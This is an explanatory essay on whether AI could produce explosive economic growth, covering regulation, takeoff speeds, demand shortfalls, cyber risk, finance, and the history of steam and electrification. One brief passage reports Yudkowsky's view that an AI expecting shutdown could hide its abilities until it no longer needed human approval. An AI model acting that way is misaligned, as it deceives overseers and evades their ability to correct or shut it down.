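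A long wait delays the first drugs, but it doesn't have to reduce the number that arrive each year afterwards. An answer in *Eli Dourado AMA*, an online question session, similarly argues that AI-discovered cures for cancer and ageing would get through approval in several years, "and then we'd have them". It also says a better policy environment is worth perhaps ten or more years of research breakthroughs. The delay still matters a lot for growth over the next 15 years. By the timings in the table, a drug that AI began to design in 2030 would reach most of its patients in about 2040.

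### Governments that would have to change first

Samuel Hammond, an economist at FAI, thinks present institutions couldn't survive even a fraction of the pace of explosive growth. At 30 per cent a year, the economy would nearly triple during a four-year wait for a permit. He argues that anyone who expects growth to overcome such obstacles is implicitly forecasting massive violations of property rights and a change of institutional regime.

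China grew by about 10 per cent a year, but from a much lower base, so its growth doesn't prove that a rich democracy could grow as fast. Hammond compares this to a car: passengers can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. The analogy is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how much growth institutions can take.

Hammond's *Ninety-five theses on AI* says governments would have to reform the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. Congress would have to pass laws at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Hammond expects an intelligence explosion to bring state collapse or a change of regime even in the best case.

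In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond argues that institutions depend on how hard it is for people to bargain and coordinate. For example, a planning office can handle its letters partly because each one takes effort to write. If AI removes that effort, the office might receive a hundred times as many applications and objections, while the law still requires an official to read them. Cheap printing was also "a mere information technology", as Hammond puts it, yet it led to civil wars before the modern nation-state emerged. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho similarly warns that AI may not produce a growth take-off without competition policy and changes to political institutions.

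### Pressure to loosen the rules

The larger the potential gains, the more a country loses by refusing them. If one country allows growth of 10 per cent a year while its rival stays at 3 per cent, its economy nearly doubles relative to the rival's in a decade. Governments that care about military power would find that hard to ignore. Large gains also leave more money to compensate the people who lose from a project, such as homeowners beside a new power line.

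But competition between companies doesn't always favour speed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo introduced its self-driving cars cautiously and came to lead the industry. Cruise moved more aggressively and lost its licence, which is largely why it fell behind. A company that expects regulators to punish accidents has good commercial reasons to move slowly.

New firms can avoid much of the work of reorganising because they have no old routines to change. *The Future and Its Friends* predicts that new institutions built around AI will outcompete some existing ones, "sometimes viciously", and that many people will fight to preserve the status quo. But a new hospital, unlike a new software company, needs licences before it can open, and existing hospitals may have a say in whether it gets them. New firms are therefore likely to speed up change least in the sectors that most worry Dourado.

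Erdil and Besiroglu ask how strict regulation of AI would have to be to prevent explosive growth. Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. Most of the world would have to keep such rules in force for decades to stop explosive growth rather than just delay it. Britain tried something similar when it banned exports of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government gave up.

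Enforcement would also get harder as AI became cheaper to train. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for image recognition every 16 months. The price of computing power halves about every two and a half years. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350,000 in ten years, and a government would have to monitor thousands of small companies instead of a few large ones. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* concludes that regulation is among the strongest objections to explosive growth, but is more likely to delay it than to prevent it.

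This is a good argument about rules on AI itself, but a weaker one about the rules Dourado describes, which already exist and which each country can keep without coordinating with others. Enforcing them also takes little surveillance, because a block of flats is much harder to hide than a computer program. Erdil and Besiroglu expect governments to treat AI more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, than like nuclear power, which governments restricted successfully. But an economy that used AI to build things would need permission for the buildings as well as for the AI.

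### Would faster growth come before the most powerful systems?

If regulation holds back the use of AI but not its development, the economy might give little warning of what AI can do. In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted a clear warning, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano reasoned that developers would build a very powerful system before an incredibly powerful one, and that people would put the earlier system to profitable use.

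Yudkowsky thinks growth could stay at about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. On this view, weaker systems will have little effect on output, partly because of regulation. An AI might drive well, but its makers would still need permission to put it on the road. A system that expected people to shut it down could also hide its abilities until it no longer needed their approval.

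Yudkowsky also argues that small technical improvements can have enormous effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 more, the reaction has all but died out after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it has grown about 22,000-fold. AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold. Scott Alexander, summarising the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), found the comparison confusing, because AI research has no equivalent of neutrons that escape or decay. Coding tools were already helping researchers a little, so the feedback loop had in a sense begun. Alexander sided mostly with Christiano, and forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction a 69 per cent chance.

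Christiano's "slow" path would still feel very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. The first row of the table shows the paper's example, in which AI output triples every year. In the second row, AI output grows tenfold every year instead. Human output stays constant in both.

| Yearly growth of AI output | Economic growth three years before the doubling year | Two years before | One year before | Doubling year |
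|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 7% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Tenfold | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% | 100% |

In the first case, output roughly doubles over the four years before the doubling year, so with a little growth in human output, Christiano's condition is just about met. In the second, growth looks ordinary until about a year before the economy doubles. Even in the first, slower case, governments would have only about three years to respond after growth first became unusual, and statistics are published late.

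Recent evidence doesn't settle the argument. Anthropic's engineers report that AI has made them about four times as productive, while US output per hour is growing at close to its usual rate. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that large gains inside AI laboratories can leave the wider economy almost unchanged. It also fits Christiano's view, which allows for ordinary growth at first. Their predictions differ little until either growth speeds up or the most powerful systems arrive without faster growth.

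### Power without growth

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP is the wrong number to watch. The important event for safety is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Kokotajlo thinks this could easily come before growth accelerates, though it could also come years later.

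AI could give somebody a lot of power while hardly changing economic output. Influencing a government may require far less AI than automating an economy. Before AI can replace millions of workers, it has to be cheaper than they are, and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. A single system that advised a political faction could be worth having even if it cost $1 million a day, or about 0.001 per cent of US GDP. Rival countries might also keep their best systems secret, and persuasive AI could make it harder for the public to agree that there was a problem.

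Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world output only began to grow much faster around 1850. Christiano replied that growth in Europe was already unusual. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500, which was already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supports the argument less than it had seemed to. It still shows that world GDP can be a poor guide to what the most powerful countries can do, but those countries' own growth may give an earlier signal.

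Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo about how dangerous AI is, but they also separate economic effects from harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they note that GDP growth has so far been average, as they would expect from a normal technology, but that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal can immediately use an AI system against a hospital that may spend years approving a similar one for its own use. They think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and want governments to strengthen defenders.

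Slow growth is therefore good evidence that people aren't yet using AI productively across the economy, but much weaker evidence about what AI could do for someone who ignored the rules. Tests of AI systems measure those capabilities more directly. Kokotajlo also thinks AI companies' share prices are a much better signal than world GDP, though still not a great one.

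## Demand, finance and fragile supply chains

Even where the rules let them use AI freely, companies will produce more with it only if somebody buys the result. Suppose AI cuts the price of legal advice by 90 per cent. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, people buy 3.2 times as much advice but spend about two-thirds less on it. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 32 times as much and spend about three times as much. The weight of legal advice in Hulten's rule therefore shrinks in the first case and grows in the second.

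### How demand for a product runs out

Demand for an industry's product can shift from high to low elasticity as the product gets cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) gives rough elasticity estimates for three US industries. The table also shows how total spending would change under each estimate if the price fell by 10 per cent.

| Industry | Early price elasticity of demand | Change in spending | Late price elasticity of demand | Change in spending |
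|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | +13% | 0.02 (1995) | −10% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +30% | 0.16 (1982) | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +84% | 0.15 (2007) | −9% |

Bessen's explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and buy it for those worth more to them than the price. In 1810 cloth was so expensive that a lower price brought in many new buyers. Once people had full wardrobes and curtains, a lower price hardly changed how much they bought. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. Later productivity gains, along with imports, reduced employment. The number of production workers in the industry that weaves cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011.

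The growth models treat the elasticity of substitution (σ) as constant. For a product that makes up a small share of people's spending, σ is close to the price elasticity of demand. If demand for thinking follows the same path as demand for cloth, the models overstate the value of making thinking almost free.

But AI may still be near the start of that path. Many people go without a lawyer, a private tutor or a second medical opinion because of the cost, and Bessen expects demand to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs. The history of three manufacturing industries can show that demand is eventually satisfied, but we can't use it to predict when that would happen for AI.

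The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle thinks economists should ask what the extra output would be for. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she points out that an hour of good reading light took three hours of work to earn in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2 per cent of UK GDP, and printing 0.5 per cent. She expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while people spend relatively more on trust, human contact and handmade things.

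This is a good reason to doubt that AI would drive growth forever, but a weaker reason to expect small gains, because light's share of spending shrank after lighting improved enormously. Growth in output depends largely on what people buy with the money they save. It can continue for a long time if they want larger homes, new medicines and travel, and somebody can supply them, but it will be limited if they want more of other people's time, since there are only so many hours in a day.

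### Who buys the output if wages fall behind?

Unlike new human workers, AI workers don't buy consumer goods. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028, imagines where that could lead. The firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, AI agents replace office workers, who then spend less. Companies that lose sales cut costs by buying more AI, and lay off more people. Unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and US share prices fall 38 per cent from their peak. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed the memo for a real fall in the market that week.

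The memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied that this is impossible, because output can only rise if consumption, investment, government spending or net exports rise with it. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a slump, because the accounts still balance if customers stop buying and companies produce less.

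Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show how this could happen. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, owners of capital save part of their income, and AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 per cent. Workers' wages all return to companies as sales, so the remaining spending, which is the owners' consumption plus all investment, has to equal capital's income. If the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed, that spending stays at 40. Output therefore falls from 100 to 93, because 43 per cent of 93 is 40. With full employment, the same technology would raise output to 110.

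Fornaro and Wolf call these numbers highly speculative and don't predict a slump. The result also depends on investment staying flat. In the model, automation makes companies want more machines, weak sales make them want fewer, and the two effects happen to cancel out.

A more extreme example comes from Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. There is also some spending that doesn't depend on current income, which rises from 38 to 40 as prices fall. Then

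output = spending that doesn't depend on income ÷ (1 − average fraction of extra income spent)

Before AI, this is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100. After AI, it is 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52. Output falls by nearly half even though the economy could produce far more. Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely, mainly because people keep finding new things to want and governments would intervene.

In the formula, investment and government payments count in the same way as the original 38. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which labour's share falls to 45 per cent and output rises by 32 per cent, would need this spending to rise from 38 to 64, an increase of about a quarter of the original GDP. But that scenario also requires additional investment of more than half of GDP each year to build the machines. During construction, demand would be more likely to be too high than too low. The danger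 of too little demand would come later, when the machines were in place and labour's share was still low.

### Why companies might automate too much

A company that foresaw weak demand might still have good reason to replace its workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which every company foresees the problem. With their illustrative figures, a task costs $100 if a worker does it and $30 if AI does. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten companies share that loss equally, the one that automates saves $70 and loses only $3.50 in sales.

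Each company therefore automates more than would be best for the companies as a group, and about twice that amount if there are very many companies. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits would change the incentive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would remove the problem.

However, their basic model is weak evidence that output would fall, because it assumes each company makes the same quantity whether or not it automates, and weaker demand only lowers the price. The model shows how companies could compete away their profits, which would hurt shareholders but give the remaining customers cheaper goods.

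### Lower prices, interest rates and transfers

In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that there would be no general shortage of demand, because remarkable new products would tempt people to spend and falling prices would make their savings worth more. AI companies also can't earn huge revenues unless somebody can afford what they sell.

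Falling prices don't shrink debts, though. A family with a $300,000 mortgage still owes $300,000 if its income and other prices fall by a fifth. In Citrini Research's scenario, the $13 trillion US mortgage market depends on the incomes of the office workers who lose their jobs. Lower prices would therefore support spending by people with savings but could reduce spending by people with debts.

Central banks can respond by cutting interest rates, which encourages people to borrow and companies to invest. Fornaro and Wolf find two difficulties. At first, full employment may require lower real wages, and because employers rarely cut pay, the central bank has to let prices rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and central banks have trouble cutting rates that far. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting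 taxes on labour, which would make workers cheaper to hire and leave them with more to spend.

Governments could also give people money directly. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, transferring 3 per cent of output a year from capital owners to workers would restore the original division of income. Imas prefers a public investment fund, like Alaska's, that pays every citizen a dividend from shares they can't sell. The fund would spread the income from capital without taxing the companies that invest in AI.

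According to Citadel Securities, a lasting collapse in demand would require much faster adoption, the replacement of nearly all workers, unlimited computing power, very little new investment and no response from governments. That combination is unlikely. A year or two of weak demand is more plausible, because companies can lay people off faster than governments can pass laws. So far there is little sign of such a slump. In the Citrini memo's scenario, productivity is booming by late 2026, but US output per hour is still growing at close to its usual rate.

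Imas also describes a slower danger, from a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which people save too little. Young workers save part of their wages, and those savings pay for machines. When software lasts longer, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent. As old code replaces new programmers, wages and savings fall, and income ends up 4.2 per cent below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to react.

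### Why losses can be larger than gains

Hulten's rule gives gains and losses the same weight, but Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that this can be badly wrong for large changes. Walmart and electricity producers each have sales worth about 4 per cent of US GDP, so under Hulten's rule a large fall in the output of either would do equal damage. The fall in electricity would actually do more, because factories without power have to stop, while Walmart's customers could go to other shops.

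Take an input that accounts for 5 per cent of spending, and let x be its quantity compared with today. With a σ of 0.5,

output = 1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05/x)

The table shows the results for this and two other values of σ.

| Quantity of the input | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | +12.2% | +4.7% | +2.2% |
| Twice as much | +3.5% | +2.6% | +1.8% |
| Half as much | −3.4% | −4.8% | −7.6% |
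| A tenth as much | −10.9% | −31.0% | −65.2% |

When an input is harder to replace, a country gains less from extra supply and loses more from a shortage. With a σ of 0.5, even an unlimited supply would add only 5.3 per cent to output. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this asymmetry nearly tripled the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s, from 0.23 to 0.61 per cent of world output. They also find that the asymmetry reduced total US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a year, as spending shifted towards sectors with slow productivity growth.

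AI could become much like electricity, a cheap service that accounts for little spending but that almost every business needs. More of it would then add little to output, but an interruption would be very expensive.

However, short interruptions would do limited harm to growth. A 31 per cent loss that lasts a week takes about 0.6 per cent off the year's output. If the interruption lasted months, people would find ways to manage without the service, and σ would rise. To keep growth low for a decade, failures would have to be frequent, or frightening enough that companies kept expensive backups or avoided AI for important work.

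Baqaee and Farhi also note that companies in the same industry can usually replace one another. If one bank's computers fail, its customers can often use another bank. That protection disappears if all the banks rely on the same AI model or software.

### Cyberattacks

Jones argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits. To raise output a lot, people have to improve nearly every link in the chain, but an attacker only has to break one. He gives the example of a criminal using an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

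The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, reports in *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions* (2026) that advanced AI models can find and exploit software flaws automatically in controlled tests, and that AI-driven attacks are becoming more complex and easier to carry out on a large scale. It expects basic precautions, such as prompt security updates and careful control of who can use a system, to provide much of the protection. A flaw in software that many companies use is more dangerous to an economy than a flaw in one company's own program.

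AI can also help defenders find flaws, but someone still has to install the fixes. AFM warns that attackers are exploiting newly discovered weaknesses increasingly quickly. Smaller institutions are especially vulnerable because they often have old systems and less developed security.

Estimates of the ordinary cost of cyber risk are modest. Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) cites an estimate, which Cowen finds realistic, that the world will spend or lose an additional $100 billion a year. That is a rise of about a fifth, and roughly 0.1 per cent of world output. The economists Baksy and Caratelli estimate a larger effect because they also count the new companies that cyber risk discourages. In their model, the risk lowers output by 1.7 per cent in total. If AI made that loss a fifth larger, output would fall by about another 0.3 per cent.

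Either figure is small compared with the gains in most AI forecasts, and it would be a level effect, not a permanent reduction in growth. But average costs are a poor guide to the damage from a rare attack on something the whole economy needs. The table above gives a better idea of what such an attack could cost, but nobody has good data on how likely one is.

### Borrowed money and share prices

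A boom in AI investment can end badly even if the technology works. Citadel Securities put AI investment at about $650 billion in early 2026, or 2 per cent of US GDP. In Fortune (2026), the strategist Joachim Klement says that the AI boom is 60 per cent larger than the dot-com bubble at its peak, and that technology investment accounts for 93 per cent of US growth. The 93 per cent figure probably exaggerates how much the economy depends on the boom, because many of the chips are imported and GDP excludes imports. If AI investment halved, the direct loss would be at most about 1 per cent of GDP.

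Debt could make the damage larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and borrows $8 billion of it for five years at 8 per cent interest. It must repay about $2 billion a year. If it earns $3 billion a year from renting out its chips and spends $0.6 billion on running costs, it has $2.4 billion left and can pay. If better chips elsewhere cut the rental price by 30 per cent, it has only $1.5 billion left and may go bankrupt.

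Its customers are better off, because computing has become cheaper, and the data centre can keep running under a new owner. But if many lenders lose money at once, they may also stop lending to sound businesses, which would delay the next round of data centres and power stations. Rapid technical progress makes this more likely, because it lowers the value of chips that companies haven't finished paying for.

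The stock market may also be inelastic, meaning that share prices react strongly to fairly small sales. In 2021, the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the value of the whole stock market by about $5. One reason is that many funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, so they don't sell much when prices rise or buy much when prices fall.

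Automated trading could cause large simultaneous sales of shares. If funds that own a fifth of the market all followed the same AI model's recommendation to sell a twentieth of their shares, they would sell 1 per cent of the market, and by Gabaix and Koijen's estimate prices would fall by about 5 per cent. If the funds used different models, some would probably buy while others sold. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another, and then quickly recovered most of the loss.

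A crash that lasts minutes hardly affects production. A lasting one would make people feel poorer, but it might reduce their spending only modestly. Fornaro and Wolf assume that rich households spend about 1 cent less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. At that rate, a loss of $10 trillion would reduce spending by $100 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of US GDP. The larger risk is probably to investment, because companies that rely on selling shares or borrowing would have less money for new equipment.

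### Trading profit is not productivity

A superintelligence could make a lot of money trading stocks while adding almost nothing to output. If it buys a share for $100 just before good news raises the price to $105, it makes $5 that the seller would otherwise have made, but the trade doesn't increase production. GDP excludes such gains but counts the fees that people pay to brokers and fund managers.

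Theft is a more extreme case of the same thing. *Who Pays?*, from the think tank CSIS, lists the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. The theft transferred that money to the hackers. By contrast, the credit company Equifax had to spend at least $1 billion on better security after a data breach, and that spending used up labor that could have gone into something else.

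Good trading has some value to others because accurate prices help investors decide which companies should get money. If an AI system recognises years early that a drug company's main product will fail, investors can fund a better company instead. Knowing this only a second before everyone else is worth a lot to the trader but almost nothing to the economy. Large AI trading profits would therefore be evidence of great ability, but poor evidence that productivity was about to rise.

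### The five conditions for double-digit growth

The five conditions that Moll and Imas set for growth above 10 per cent a year combine problems of demand and fragility with those of automation:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on human contact, jobs too messy to automate or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
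3. Somebody buys the output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, so that technology improves explosively.

If each condition had a 70 per cent chance and they were unrelated, all five would hold only 17 per cent of the time. But they are related, because an AI system good enough to automate most work would probably also be good at research, and a building boom would provide some of the demand.

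The conditions also aren't equally necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an economy that can build AI workers cheaply enough grows very fast even if its technology never improves, so the fifth condition would help but may not be essential. Cyberattacks would have to be far more destructive than present estimates suggest to keep growth below 10 per cent for years. The third condition is most likely to fail for a short time, if layoffs come before the investment or the government's response.

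The second is harder to meet. Suppose the goods that AI automates make up half of all spending and their output grows by 30 per cent a year, while the output of everything else grows by 2 per cent. GDP then grows by 16 per cent at first. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5, people spend a shrinking share of their money on the automated goods as these get cheaper. Growth falls below 10 per cent after about four years and below 5 per cent after about nine, although AI is still improving just as fast. To keep growth above 10 per cent, AI would have to keep taking over the work that people were starting to spend more on, such as building and nursing.

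## Case histories: steam, electricity and computers

Economists who expect AI to raise output slowly often point to earlier technologies. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all went on sale decades before they made much difference to national productivity. But the delays had different causes, and a superintelligence could shorten some much more than others.

### Steam power in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. It burned less than half as much coal as the older Newcomen engines that pumped water out of mines. Yet in 1830 Britain's steam engines supplied about 160,000 horsepower in total, no more than its water wheels, and made up only about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital.

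*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates steam's contribution to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

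Each figure combines the effect of more engines per worker with the effect of cheaper power. For example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, at 1900 prices. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910, that saved about £38 million a year, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over the 40 years, the saving comes to about 0.05 percentage points a year. The extra engines added another 0.09 points a year.

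Steam power per worker grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year in every period, so steam contributed little at first because there were very few engines, not because they were spreading unusually slowly. Income from steam engines was about 0.1 per cent of national income before 1800 and 2.2 per cent after 1870, so by Hulten's rule the same growth rate added about 20 times as much to productivity growth in the later period.

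Most mill owners had good reason to wait before switching to steam. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in 1800 and still about £20 in 1830. Owners with a good stream already had power, and water remained competitive for many purposes. In the United States, steam did not become cheaper for manufacturers in most places until the 1850s.

Steam engines came to need much less coal mainly because they ran at higher pressure, which required boilers that wouldn't burst. Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century for the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was very expensive. Textile mills couldn't use them profitably until the Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when progress in the theory of heat made clear why it saved fuel. For work that took Watt's engine 12.5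 pounds of coal, a mid-century high-pressure engine needed 5 pounds, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2.

Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power. Farms and most services other than transport used hardly any.

Railways grew much faster. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and Britain had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s. By 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30 per cent of GDP. Railways account for most of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870, so much of the gain came from a new use for the engine, which people built up within a few decades once the engine was good enough.

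The contributions in the table add up to a rise in output per worker of a little over a fifth over 150 years, of which only about 1 percentage point came in the first 70. The method leaves out the further inventions that steam made possible. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals. They were probably more important later, when smoother engines helped factories to grow and steamships made trade cheaper. Including them would increase both steam's total effect and the share of it that came after 1850.

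### How motors changed the American factory

Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to the History News Network, but an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' accounts from the time to explain what had to change first.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned steel or iron shafts, about three inches thick, that ran the length of the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts overhead ran all day, even if only one machine was working, and moving them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the main shaft broke, all the machines in a room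 stopped.

Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first most of them put a motor where the engine had been, an arrangement called electric line shaft drive. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but its shafts, belts and rows of looms stayed as they were.

With group drive, each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops, and could switch off the motors in any workshop that wasn't busy. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of a factory's costs, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of total costs.

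Unit drive put a motor on every machine and did away with the shafts, so factories could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. If a metal part had to be cut, drilled and polished, the drills in an old factory might be at the far end of the room or on another floor, and somebody had to carry the part there and back. With unit drive, the three machines could stand side by side. This mattered because, by one estimate from 1934, moving materials accounted for over 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill.

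With the ceiling clear, overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and roofs could be lighter and have skylights. A breakdown also stopped one machine instead of a roomful. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker told a meeting of engineers that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Such reports came mostly from enthusiasts, so they probably describe the better results. But even a much smaller gain would have been worth more than all the coal.

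A factory owner could get the coal savings by buying a few motors, but the larger gains needed a new layout and often a new building. Multi-storey mills made sense when every machine had to be near one engine. Unit drive worked best in a long single-storey building, where materials could go in at one end and come out at the other. By contrast, manufacturers who switched from water to steam earlier in the century hadn't needed to redesign their factories.

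Unit drive also cost more to install. Each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest work, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Manufacturers were also slow to offer suitable machines. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Few owners would scrap equipment that worked. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

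### The productivity surge of the 1920s

The table combines the motor shares from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* with the change in factory productivity over the ten years before each date.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour, change over ten years | Output per unit of capital, change over ten years |
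|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | +27% | −23% |
| 1899 | 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

By 1919 motors supplied more than half of the power, but productivity growth hadn't sped up at all. Then it jumped. (The 1929 share somewhat exaggerates how far electricity had spread, because unit drive needs so much more motor capacity.)

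Factory electrification became a standard comparison for new technologies after David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, applied it to the disappointing early results of computers. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give a fuller account. TFP in US manufacturing grew by only 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919, then by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have affected nearly all of manufacturing rather than a few star industries.

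David and Wright attribute the long wait mostly to old factories that were still too useful to replace. Expensive electricity was another reason. In 1909 manufacturers still generated their own power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. After about 1914, large power stations and regional networks made bought electricity much cheaper, and by 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent. When investment boomed in the 1920s, companies finally built factories around unit drive.

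But electricity was only one cause of the decade's productivity growth. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year were arriving in the United States. The First World War and then new laws ended that, and by the early 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, after inflation, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and had more reason to save labour. Many also copied Henry Ford's assembly line. Estimates of electricity's contribution, including David's own, range from a quarter to half of the decade's TFP growth in manufacturing. Across the whole private economy, TFP rose by about 22 per cent in ten years, which is fast but far from explosive.

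### Did electricity really take 40 years to pay off?

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) finds that, contrary to the usual account, electricity brought "rapid and long-lasting" gains in labour productivity. Companies soon added capital and reorganised their work. Productivity rose without any increase in jobs where firms were initially large, while output and employment both grew where firms were initially small.

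Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, follows 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, when the share that used electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10 per cent and their TFP by about 9 per cent, compared with mills that didn't. The study tracks the same mills over time, so the gain isn't just because well-run mills electrified sooner. Extra machinery and power explain little of the gain, which suggests that it came mainly from rearranging the factory. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also considerably more productive than those that kept some steam or water power.

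Both studies suggest that a factory didn't have to wait decades to benefit from electrifying. Much of the national delay came from factories that hadn't yet electrified. Damron finds that mills with water power were slower to switch than mills with steam engines, probably because they had more money tied up in their old equipment. In other industries, corporations electrified more often than partnerships or individual owners, mostly because they had more capital. Being within 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant also made electrification more likely.

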